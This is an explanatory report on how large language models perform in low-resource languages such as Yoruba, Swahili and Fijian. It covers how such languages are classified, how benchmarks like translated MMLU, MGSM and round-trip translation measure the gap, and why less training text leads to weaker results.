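# How well large language models handle low-resource languages, and whether newer generations close the gap

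## Which languages count as low-resource, and which models are compared?

Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text, most of it in English or a few other widely written languages. People who use them in Yoruba, Amharic or Quechua tend to get worse answers. More than 7,000 languages are in use today, but *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, estimates that fewer than a hundred have enough digital text to influence how a modern model trains.

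Whether newer models narrow the gap depends partly on which languages and models one compares. Researchers define "low-resource" in several ways, and developers make very different claims about which languages their models handle.

### How a model learns a language

Developers build a model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. A tokenizer cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

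A pretrained model has learned grammar and many facts, but it only continues text. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions. Meta post-trained Llama 3 first on example requests with good answers, then on people's judgements about which of two answers was better.

A language can lack data for pretraining, which needs only raw text, or for post-training, which needs labelled data. Labelled data consists of examples prepared for a purpose, such as a question with a model answer. According to Zamir and colleagues, most low-resource languages have too few of these examples. They made up the shortfall by translating examples from languages that have more.

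A low-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data for training. Two measures make this definition more precise.

### The six resource classes

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the older classification. It sorts languages into six groups by the number of labelled datasets each has in two large research catalogues and the number of pages in its Wikipedia, which serves as a measure of raw text. Each dataset counts once, whatever its size.

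| Class | Nickname | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish, Swahili, Amharic | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
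| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 contains 88% of the languages in the study, and these languages have almost no data of either kind. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the classes by comparing Dutch with Somali. The two had fairly similar numbers of native speakers, about 29 million for Dutch and 18 million for Somali. But Dutch had some 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogued datasets to Somali's two.

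*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) still uses the Joshi classes, listing one for each of its 120 languages that has one, with Assamese in class 1 and Afrikaans in class 3. But Zamir and colleagues point out that the scale predates modern language models and that the amount of web text in many languages has changed a good deal since. They propose four tiers based on word count in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. Their low-resource tier runs from 5 million to 2 billion words. For languages with less text, they judge direct training infeasible and recommend machine translation into and out of English instead.

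### Common Crawl share

The other measure is a language's percentage of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. It became the usual proxy for a language's share of training text because developers train models on the archive, which was the main source for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Common Crawl runs a language detector on each HTML page and records the page's main language.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives the share of a 2026 crawl held by each of the 30 languages in its benchmark. English has 41.06%, followed by German with 5.98%, Japanese with 5.72% and Simplified Chinese with 4.99%. Quechua, Guarani and Tigrinya each have about 0.001%. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, have the smallest shares, at about 0.0001% each, or roughly one page for every 400,000 in English. Zamir and colleagues report that twenty languages supply about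 90% of the text in the whole archive.

Researchers then divide this scale into bands. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) counts a language as high-resource above 1%, medium from 0.1% to 1%, low from 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low below that. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a single low band for everything under 0.1%, which includes Tamil, Urdu, Burmese and Swahili. It classifies Indonesian as high-resource, though Joshi and colleagues had placed it in class 3. It lists Bengali as medium-resource by Common Crawl share but as low-resource in the safety test set it borrows.

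The numbers are based on page counts, so a stub counts the same as a long article. The detector recognises only 160 languages, so most of the world's languages have no figure. Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, including Khmer, Tigrinya, Assamese and Dzongkha, so the smallest shares are among the least certain.

A language's share of the web can also differ from its share of training text. Non-English pages make up nearly three fifths of Common Crawl, but multilingual text made up only 8% of the tokens in Llama 3's pretraining mix, compared with 25% for mathematics and reasoning and 17% for computer code. Meta chose the amount by experiment, balancing performance in English against performance in other languages. That 8% comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, roughly two thirds of everything Meta used to pretrain Llama 2, so the amount of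 text in a language can grow many times over while its percentage stays small. Most closed developers do not publish such a breakdown, so researchers use Common Crawl instead.

### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers and makes up 0.010% of Common Crawl, while Icelandic has about 370,000 speakers and makes up 0.038%, which is around 800 times as many pages per speaker. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's small share to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Plenty of Tagalog speakers are online, but much of what they read and write there is in English. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

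Swahili is the standard example, but estimates of how many people speak it vary widely. Joshi and colleagues used 18 million. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, gives a range of 71 to 106 million. In Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo put it at 200 million and contrasted Swahili with Welsh, which has far fewer speakers but is much better documented. Part of the spread probably comes from whether one counts second-language speakers. This choice also affects the count for Amharic, for which *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) lists 32 million native speakers and 57 million in all.

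By any of these measures, Swahili has little text for its number of speakers. *ChatGPT Beyond English* puts its Common Crawl share at 0.0077%, in the extremely low band. Yet Swahili has a lot of text by African standards. In MADLAD, another large web collection, *AfrIFact* finds about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 630 of Hausa, 509 of Amharic and 239 of Yoruba. Yoruba has perhaps half as many speakers as Swahili but a tenth of the text. A good result in Swahili is therefore weak evidence about Yoruba, although many studies would put both in the same category.

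Some researchers object that counting data misses much of what the label "low-resource" is meant to capture. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers on low-resource languages and found no consensus on the term. Lack of data was the most common criterion, but papers also cited too few linguists or native speakers, missing software tools, and a language's exclusion from schools and government. Its examples include Warlpiri, in Australia, and Numma-guhooni, in Kenya. Both are in class 0, but Warlpiri has four times as many speakers and is stable, while Numma-guhooni is endangered. The objection is fair and matters most for understanding what a community needs from language technology, but the amount of text is a more direct measure for predicting how a model will perform.

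### Closed and open-weight models

People can use a closed model, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only through its developer's service, either an app or a paid programming interface. The developer can change or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, subject to its licence.

Whether a model's weights are open matters for small languages, because people outside the company that built it need the weights to continue its training. Zamir and colleagues made models for Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and for Māori by further pretraining an existing multilingual model and then blending the new weights with the old.

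An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the Open Source Initiative does not recognise Llama 3.3's licence, and Meta does not disclose the training process in the model's documentation. Outsiders can run and retrain such a model, but they cannot check how much Amharic was in its training data.

### The 2024 cohort

The table lists the main models of 2024 with the languages their developers named for them.

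| Model | Developer | Month in 2024 | Access | Languages the developer named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, Claude 3.5 | Anthropic | March, June | Closed | Spanish, Japanese and French, as examples, for Claude 3 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May | Closed | 20 shown at launch, from English to Gujarati |
| o1 | OpenAI | September (preview), December | Closed | 14 besides English in OpenAI's own testing, Swahili and Yoruba among them |
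| Gemini 1.5 | Google | February | Closed | More than 35, including Swahili |
| Llama 3 | Meta | April | Open-weight | English |
| Llama 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | Meta | July, September, December | Open-weight | English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish, Thai |
| Gemma 2 | Google | June | Open-weight | Training text mainly English |
| Qwen2 | Alibaba | June | Open-weight | English, Chinese and 27 others |
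| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September | Open-weight | More than 29 |
| Aya 23, Aya Expanse | Cohere | May, October | Open-weight | 23 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July | Open-weight | "Dozens", with 11 named besides English |

The developers' claims in the last column differ in strength. OpenAI listed 20 languages for GPT-4o to illustrate how compactly its new tokenizer handled them, and the 14 for o1 are those in which it ran an exam. Neither list guarantees quality. Meta's model card for *Llama 3.1 8B* is the most explicit. It lists eight supported languages and places use in any other outside the intended scope. According to the card, the model was trained on a broader set, and developers may adapt it to other languages at their own responsibility. Each of Meta's eight languages makes up more than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Qwen2's list includes languages with smaller shares, such as Burmese,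 Khmer, Lao and Tagalog, but none native to sub-Saharan Africa.

Meta lists Thai, but not Yoruba, as a supported language for Llama 3.1, so only a poor score in Thai would contradict its claims. A poor score in Yoruba is still informative, since people use models in whatever language they speak.

A new generation means a successor in the same family, as Llama 3 is to Llama 2 or GPT-4o to GPT-4. Point releases complicate this definition a little. Meta pretrained the April versions of Llama 3 on multilingual text but intended them for use in English, and it claimed support for eight languages only with Llama 3.1, three months later. OpenAI's o1 is also hard to classify because it works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI offered it alongside GPT-4o rather than as a replacement.

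All the large developers have since released newer models. As of December 2026, Anthropic's leading public model is Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's is GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's is Gemini 4. Among the open-weight families, Llama 4 followed Llama 3, although Meta's most capable models are now called Muse. Gemma is in its fourth generation, Alibaba followed Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and Mistral followed Large 2 with Large 3. Tests in low-resource languages lag some way behind these releases. Burkert and colleagues published results in August 2026 for more than 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 31B.

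## How is a gap between languages measured?

The simplest way to measure a language gap is to give a model the same questions in English and in another language, then subtract the second score from the first. The result also depends on who translated the questions, how a program marked the answers, which languages the testers picked and which formula they used. These choices can matter more than the model. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) corrected the translations and marking of a widely used mathematics test, and GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

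### Translated exams

Most published measurements of the gap use translations of MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), an English exam with about 14,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Translation keeps the questions constant, so a model cannot score lower in Swahili merely because the exam covers harder material. Such an exam mainly measures knowledge and reading, because the model picks a letter and never has to write Swahili. Burkert and colleagues point out that a model can pick correctly without any feel for the grammar.

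OpenAI hired professional translators to put MMLU into the 14 languages in which it tested o1. Anthropic tests Claude on the same translations. Anthropic argues in *Multilingual Support* that human translators make the scores more trustworthy, especially for low-resource languages like Yoruba.

A test in fourteen languages leaves out most low-resource ones. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42, including English. The team ran MMLU through Google Translate, then recruited people to check as much of the output as possible. Paid professionals reviewed Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers reviewed eleven more languages, each of which needed at least 50 human-translated samples to qualify. The team used OpenAI's translations for ten others, which left sixteen with only machine translation.

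Translations are checked least in the languages with the least data. Singh and colleagues class 13 of their languages as low-resource, and of these only Swahili and Yoruba have professional translations. Volunteers worked on the Amharic, Sinhala and Telugu translations. The other eight languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Somali and Nepali, have unreviewed output from Google Translate, so a poor score in Igbo could be due to the model, the translation or both.

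*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English exam with ten options per question, and contains the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated every question, then reviewed and revised its translation. A second model checked for serious discrepancies, with OpenAI's o3 used for Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and GPT-4.1 for the rest. In 15 languages, two professional translators also rated a sample from 1 to 5. Ratings for translation accuracy averaged 4.90 in Korean and 4.70 in Chinese, against 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Only the Yoruba law questions scored badly enough for the team to translate them again. The translations are good but slightly worse in the languages where models also do worst, which probably adds a little to the measured gap.

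### What translation errors do to a score

Reviewers of Global-MMLU edited 36.9% of the samples they looked at. Some of those edits only made a sentence more fluent, so the share of questions that had become wrong or unanswerable was smaller.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimated how much translation errors affect test scores, using machine translations of five English tests, including MMLU, into official languages of the European Union. Some of the errors are easy to miss. In one French question, "wrong" became "faux", which turned a moral judgement into a factual one. In a Slovene arithmetic problem, feet became metres, so the sum no longer worked. After controlling for flaws in the English originals and for whether a model could answer the English version, the researchers found that translation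 errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 points.

That estimate is rough, because language models marked the errors and even the best of them, GPT-5.2, agreed only moderately with professional linguists. Still, the drops were similar whichever of the four models marked the errors. When Thellmann and colleagues estimated what the scores would have been without the errors, the scores changed but the ranking of the systems mostly did not. A machine-translated exam is therefore a better guide to which of two models is stronger in Slovene than to how far either model's Slovene lags behind its English.

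Machine-translating a test seems to raise models' scores in Yoruba. Singh and colleagues compared models' scores on human and machine translations of MMLU questions that require cultural knowledge. In French, models generally did better on the human version, but in Yoruba GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine version. The team suspects that much of the Yoruba these models learned from was machine-translated, which would make Google's translation more similar to their training data than a professional's. They did not test this. If they are right, unreviewed machine translation inflates scores in the languages that have the least text.

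### Western questions

Even a perfect translation of MMLU would still be a largely American exam. Singh and colleagues had at least three annotators label each of 2,850 English questions from MMLU, 50 per subject. By majority vote, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture and 1.1% for African culture. The annotators labelled every Moral Scenarios question as culturally specific because the subject's instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

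The evidence is mixed on whether culturally specific questions widen the gap. On the full exam, models scored higher on these questions than on the rest. Most of them come from the humanities and social sciences, where models do well, while much of the rest is science and medicine. On a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, models did worse on the culturally specific questions. Scores on those questions also varied more from language to language.

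The bigger problem is that a good score in a language may not show that a model knows about the places where people speak it. For example, a model that does well on MMLU in Yoruba can answer questions about US history in Yoruba, but this is little evidence that it knows any Nigerian history.

### Reading comprehension and school mathematics

Belebele requires much less outside knowledge. As *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023) describes, a model reads a short passage, about 79 words long in English, and answers a four-option question about it. The same 900 questions on 488 passages appear in 122 language variants, which cover 115 languages, some in more than one script. Since the answer depends on the passage, a low score is fairly direct evidence that the model has trouble reading the language. But like MMLU, Belebele does not test writing.

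Math problems are also useful for comparing languages, because the arithmetic is the same in every language. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math), which has 250 English word problems with human translations into ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Bengali. Each answer is a number, so guessing rarely works. PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, averaged 55%. By 2024 the leading models scored about 90%. In *simple-evals*, its public code for running such tests, OpenAI describes MGSM as saturated for its newer models.

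At that level, small faults in a test matter a lot. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French. There is no obvious reason for a model to do worse in French than in Swahili, and other models also did badly in French, so Peter and colleagues went through the failures.

Much of the trouble came from the marking. The usual program deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, but French often uses a comma for decimals and a full stop for thousands. The program therefore read a correct "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2. Better marking alone raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points. In Bengali, Google's Gemma 3 27B often answered in Bengali numerals, which the program did not handle. Once it did, the model's score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% on the same questions.

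The human translations also contained errors. In one German problem, an orange costs five times less than a watermelon, but in the English version it costs 5 less. Correcting the questions raised GPT-5's French score by another 8.4 points, leaving it three questions behind its English score.

The repair method favours a small gap. The team took questions that most strong models got wrong, retranslated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and repeated the process or reworded the English if the models still failed. The corrected test is therefore unlikely to reveal questions that strong models fail because their French is weak. But more than half of the French improvement came from the marking fix, which is separate from this procedure. Smaller models still had a clear gap on the corrected test. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

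Marking probably distorts other tests too. In MMLU-ProX, the small Chinese model InternLM3-8B scored 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech. Guessing among ten options would earn about 10%, so the zero almost certainly means the marking program could not find an answer in the model's Czech output.

### Exams written in the language itself

For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 197,243 untranslated multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams in 52 countries. The exams include university entrance papers, medical and legal licensing tests, and driving tests. About 40% of the questions came from existing datasets such as ArabicMMLU, and native speakers checked the rest. The team judged that about a third of the questions would have the same answer everywhere, while answers to the others could depend on local law, history or practice.

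INCLUDE comes closer than translated MMLU to testing what people in the countries it covers need a model to know, but it cannot measure the gap between languages. Each language has its own exams, with no common scale of difficulty, so a lower score in Persian than in Greek may mean only that the Persian exams are harder. M-GATE's grammar task has the same limitation. Both tests can still show whether a new model does better than an old one in the same language.

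INCLUDE also suggests how much scores depend on the prompt. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored 37.2% when the instructions were in the language of the question and 46.0% when they were in English. Llama 3.1 70B, with English instructions both times, scored 70.7% after seeing five sample questions with answers, but 56.0% when told to think step by step without any samples. OpenAI also warns in its own test code that scores are sensitive to the prompt. Subtracting one study's Yoruba score from another study's English score is therefore unreliable, even when both used the same exam.

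The size of a test limits how small a gap it can detect. The last column below gives the standard 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), for a model that scores p = 80% on n questions.

| Test | Languages | Questions per language | Chance level | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's MMLU | English and 14 others | About 14,000 | 25% | ±0.7 points |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 14,000 | 25% | ±0.7 points |
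| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 | 10% | ±0.7 points |
| Belebele | 122 variants | 900 | 25% | ±2.6 points |
| INCLUDE (standard subset) | 44 | Up to 550 | 25% | ±3.3 points |
| MGSM | English and 10 others | 250 | Near 0 | ±5.0 points |

A three-point gap on MGSM could easily be noise, while on MMLU it would be well outside the margin.

### Translation against a reference

Researchers often ask a model to translate, which tests writing as well as reading. The standard test material is FLORES-200, which contains the same texts in 200 languages. Meta's NLLB (No Language Left Behind) team released it in 2022. A program compares the model's translation with a human reference translation. BLEU, the oldest common measure, counts the runs of words that the two share. Another measure, chrF, counts shared runs of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still gets some credit. COMET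 is a trained model that predicts how a person would rate the translation.

All of these metrics need good reference translations, which are scarce in low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues add that the metrics tend to penalise correct translations that use different words from the reference, and that they match human judgement least well when the translations are good or the language has few references.

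A strong language model could also grade the translation directly, but it would have to know the language at least as well as the model under test. For Dzongkha or Fijian, such a grader may not exist.

### Round-trip translation

M-GATE gets around this by bringing every translation back into English before anyone grades it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The team prepared 100 short English sentences that are easy to damage in translation. Language models drafted candidates and experts revised them. For all but a few simple control sentences, the team also wrote down the meaning that has to survive. One example accuses a man of dishonesty while denying any accusation.
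2. The model under test translates each sentence into one of 29 languages.
3. In a separate request, with no access to the original, the same model translates its own output back into English.
4. Three small models from different companies (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) compare the returned sentence with the original and score it from 1 to 5. M-GATE averages the three scores and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.

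The judges are not allowed to mark down a paraphrase. "Raining cats and dogs" can still earn a 5 if it comes back as "raining heavily", but the veiled accusation earns a 3 if it comes back as a plain remark that the figures don't match. Scores are comparable across languages because all languages share the same English sentences and the judges read only English. However, some languages are further from English than others, so a lower score in Japanese than in Spanish may partly reflect the difficulty of the language pair.

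Early versions of the test were too easy, with four strong models all averaging between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. Burkert and colleagues tried 133 new sentences and found that most of the expected difficulties, such as idioms and dates, no longer gave the best models trouble. The models still struggled with passages about two people of the same sex, where they have to work out who "she" is. Their translations conveyed the events but often not who did what. The team added 22 such items and reports its main results on the hardest 50 sentences.

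To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 round trips without seeing the judges' marks. The sample covered 12 languages, from German to Tigrinya and Dzongkha, with equal numbers of bad, middling and good results. The linguists' average scores correlated with the judges' average scores at r = 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pairs of linguists correlated at about 0.71. Comparing these two figures slightly favors the judges, because averages are less noisy than individual ratings. A single judge and a single linguist correlated at about 0.65. Agreement was about as strong for low-resource languages (0.78) as for high-resource ones (0.80).

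The judges also scored high-resource round trips 0.29 points lower than the linguists did on the five-point scale, but gave low-resource ones the same scores on average. Burkert and colleagues correctly note that this does not affect the ranking of models. However, if the pattern holds outside the sample, M-GATE understates the gap between high- and low-resource languages by about 0.07 on its 0-to-1 scale. This is small next to the difference between German, at 0.88, and Fijian, at 0.29.

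A more serious objection to round trips is that errors can cancel. If a model translated "it's raining cats and dogs" into Fijian word for word, a Fijian reader might be baffled, but the same model could translate it back word for word and recover the original. The model can also garble a good translation on the way back. The linguists' check does not help, because they saw only the two English sentences and not the Fijian. The final score also does not distinguish a failure to write Fijian from a failure to read it.

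In reply, Burkert and colleagues cite earlier research in which round-trip scores correlated with human ratings of one-way translations, and a 2026 study that found the scores agreed strongly with human preferences for leading models. This evidence supports using round trips to compare models or to detect large differences between languages. A high score does not prove that a Fijian speaker would find the translation natural.

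### Four ways to express a gap

Even when the scores are sound, different ways of calculating the gap can give conflicting results. Let E be a model's English score, L its score in the other language and c the chance level, all in percent. The table applies four formulas to two Claude models from late 2024, using Anthropic's reported scores on OpenAI's translated MMLU.

| Measure | Formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
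|---|---|---|---|
| English score | E | 90.1% | 81.5% |
| Yoruba score | L | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| Language gap | E − L | 31.6 points | 43.9 points |
| Relative score | 100 × L ÷ E | 65% | 46% |
| Chance-corrected Yoruba score | 100 × (L − c) ÷ (100 − c) | 45% | 17% |
| Error ratio | (100 − L) ÷ (100 − E) | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Haiku, the smaller and cheaper model, looks worse by both language gap and relative score, and correcting for chance makes it look worse still. Random guessing would score about 25%, so Haiku's 37.6% is what one would expect from a model that could answer 17% of the questions and guessed on the rest. Without the correction, Sonnet would get a relative score of 28% even if it guessed every answer in Yoruba.

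By error ratio, though, Haiku has the smaller gap. It makes 3.4 times as many mistakes in Yoruba as in English, while Sonnet makes 4.2 times as many. Haiku's ratio is lower only because it does worse in English, where it gets 18.5% of questions wrong and Sonnet gets 9.9% wrong. Sonnet is also more accurate in Yoruba, with 41.5% of questions wrong compared with Haiku's 62.4%.

The same thing can happen between generations of models. Suppose a successor to Sonnet scored 95% in English and 75% in Yoruba. The gap would shrink from 31.6 points to 20, and the relative score would rise from 65% to 79%. But the error ratio would rise from 4.2 to 5, so someone could truthfully report that the disparity had grown. The error ratio is useful because it shows how much more often a model fails Yoruba speakers than English speakers. However, it becomes unstable as English scores approach 100%, because a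 handful of faulty English questions can then change it a lot. The score in the language should appear beside any of these measures.

### The choice of languages

Many studies report one gap per model, the difference in performance between its best and worst languages. Adding a language can only widen this gap or leave it unchanged, so the result depends heavily on which languages are included.

For *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025), Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian translated 100 templates for school mathematics problems from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba. The names and numbers in each template can vary. Google Translate produced the first drafts, and at least two native speakers of each language checked them. The team generated 50 problems from each template and tested six open-weight models on a sample of 500 problems per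 language. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst language, in percentage points, as more languages are included.

| Model | English, French, Spanish | Plus Arabic and Hindi | Plus Yoruba | Score in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 6.2 | 11.0 | 71.6 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6 | 27.4 | 73.0 | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.4 | 27.4 | 64.4 | 12.6% |
| Aya 23 35B | 4.4 | 17.6 | 57.4 | 3.8% |
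| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.0 | 33.2 | 56.8 | 5.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 33.8 | 44.2 | 4.4% |

Measured across five languages, Aya Expanse has a gap of 11 points and appears to work about equally well in all of them. Adding Yoruba raises the gap to 71.6 points. Yoruba is not one of the languages Cohere built the model for.

The Yoruba column shows another weakness of the gap as a measure. Qwen3 8B has the widest gap of the six models but also the best Yoruba score. Mistral 7B has the narrowest gap because it also does poorly in English, at 48.6%. When every model does very badly in a language, the gap mostly reflects each model's English score.

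An average over languages can hide a failure in one of them. Aya Expanse's gap from English averages about 6 points over four languages, and adding Yoruba raises the average only to 19, even though the gap for Yoruba alone is roughly 70 points.

The measured gap also depends on the task. Ojewale and colleagues also tested instruction-following, where a model must write text that obeys rules a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words. Between English, French and Spanish, Aya Expanse's gap was 4.2 points on Belebele and 25.9 on instruction-following. Some of the instruction-following gap may come from rules devised with English in mind, although the team removed prompts that made no sense in scripts without capital letters. Even so, a model that reads French almost as well as English can be much less reliable at following instructions when it writes in French.

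## Why do models do worse in languages with little training data?

Models do worse in low-resource languages partly because they have less text to learn from. Usually the available text is also of poorer quality, tokenizers split it into more pieces, and developers do little post-training in these languages. Experiments on models' internal layers also suggest that a model often finds the right answer but fails to express it in a low-resource language.

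### Amount of text

The clearest evidence that the amount of text matters comes from M-GATE's round-trip translation test. Burkert and colleagues compared each language's average score, over all the models they tested, with the logarithm of its Common Crawl share. The correlation across 29 languages was r = 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94). Between German and Fijian, each tenfold drop in share goes with a loss of about 0.12 on M-GATE's 0-to-1 scale.

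The 29 languages are not independent evidence, because related languages share a history and often a similar level of resources. Burkert and colleagues therefore averaged each language family into a single point, and the correlation across the 15 groups was still 0.89. It was also 0.86 among the 10 Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other 19, so the pattern is not just due to European languages being easy for models that learn mostly from English.

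A correlation of 0.86 still leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained. Maltese makes up only 0.003% of the crawl, the same share as Kinyarwanda, yet it scores about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings sustained investment and parallel text (documents that exist in two languages).

Training experiments give more direct evidence than Common Crawl shares, because the researchers choose the mix themselves. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 of them, on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts unseen text) from its size and its training data:

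loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the effective amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model size and unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Making the model larger shrinks only the second term. If a language has little text to learn from, the third term stays large however large the model is.

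Going through the same text again helps, but less each time. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on T tokens in all, counting repeats, Longpre and colleagues take the effective amount to be

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1))) ÷ λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. No matter how many passes the model makes, the result never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). Hindi and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as much text as English in the collection the team used. In both languages, extra computing brought diminishing returns after many passes.

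The languages behaved much alike until the training data ran out. For separate models trained on English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, the six curves were nearly parallel. This suggests that Swahili is not inherently harder for a model to learn. Additional Swahili text helps a model about as much as additional English text, but less Swahili text is available.

### Help from other languages

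A model can also learn something about Swahili from text in other languages. Longpre and colleagues therefore count a language's own text plus a weighted portion of the other text in the training mix. Their formula explained 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual models when it counted only the language's own text, and 98% when it included the other text. Giving separate weights to the three languages that most often accompanied the target language in training raised the share explained for new mixtures from 66% to 82%.

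*ShapleyLaw* (2026) supports this with a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It combines the help a language gets from all the others into one number, which explained more than 98% of the variation in loss for each of English, French, German and Korean, though none of these is a low-resource language.

Some languages help a model learn a target language more than others do. Longpre and colleagues trained models on equal parts of two languages and counted how many tokens each model needed to match one trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language neither helps nor interferes, the model needs 84 billion tokens in total. The second language helped if the model needed fewer than that and interfered if it needed more. The team measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest.

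English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs of languages in the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs in different scripts, where zero means no effect and negative scores mean interference. A shared script therefore seems mostly to limit interference. Longpre and colleagues think the main reason is that languages in the same script can share tokens. Belonging to the same family also helped, but less. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language.

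Few other languages use the scripts of Tigrinya and Dzongkha, so models probably learn less about them from text in other languages than they do about languages in the Latin script. But using the Latin script doesn't guarantee a high score. Fijian, Quechua and Guarani all use it and score about 0.3 on M-GATE.

Adding languages to a model of fixed size tends to make it worse in each of them, because they have to share a limited number of parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could quadruple the number of languages without losing quality in any of them by making the model 1.4 times as large and training it on 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then need about a third less text, because training on one language also improves the model in others. The estimate assumes that the developer samples text equally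 from every language.

Real training data is often heavily skewed toward some languages. XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, was trained on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua, though Quechua has more speakers (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024, *Goldfish*). BLOOM, from the same year, had only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language with about 8 million speakers, in a corpus of 1.61 terabytes.

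Chang and colleagues trained small models for 350 languages, each on a single language. The largest had 125 million parameters and trained on at most the equivalent of a gigabyte of English text. In 98 of 204 languages, the small model predicted text better than the multilingual models BLOOM, MaLA-500 and two versions of XGLM, each at least ten times its size. Even a bigram model, which predicts each token from only the previous one, beat BLOOM in 20 of the 46 languages that both BLOOM and the test covered.

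The small models did much worse on tasks that need more than grammar. They averaged 28.2% on Belebele's four-option reading questions, barely above chance, as did multilingual models of similar size. Chang and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may carry over between languages more easily than grammar does. If so, training on a large multilingual corpus would mostly help a model reason in a small language, and the model would still need text in that language to learn its grammar.

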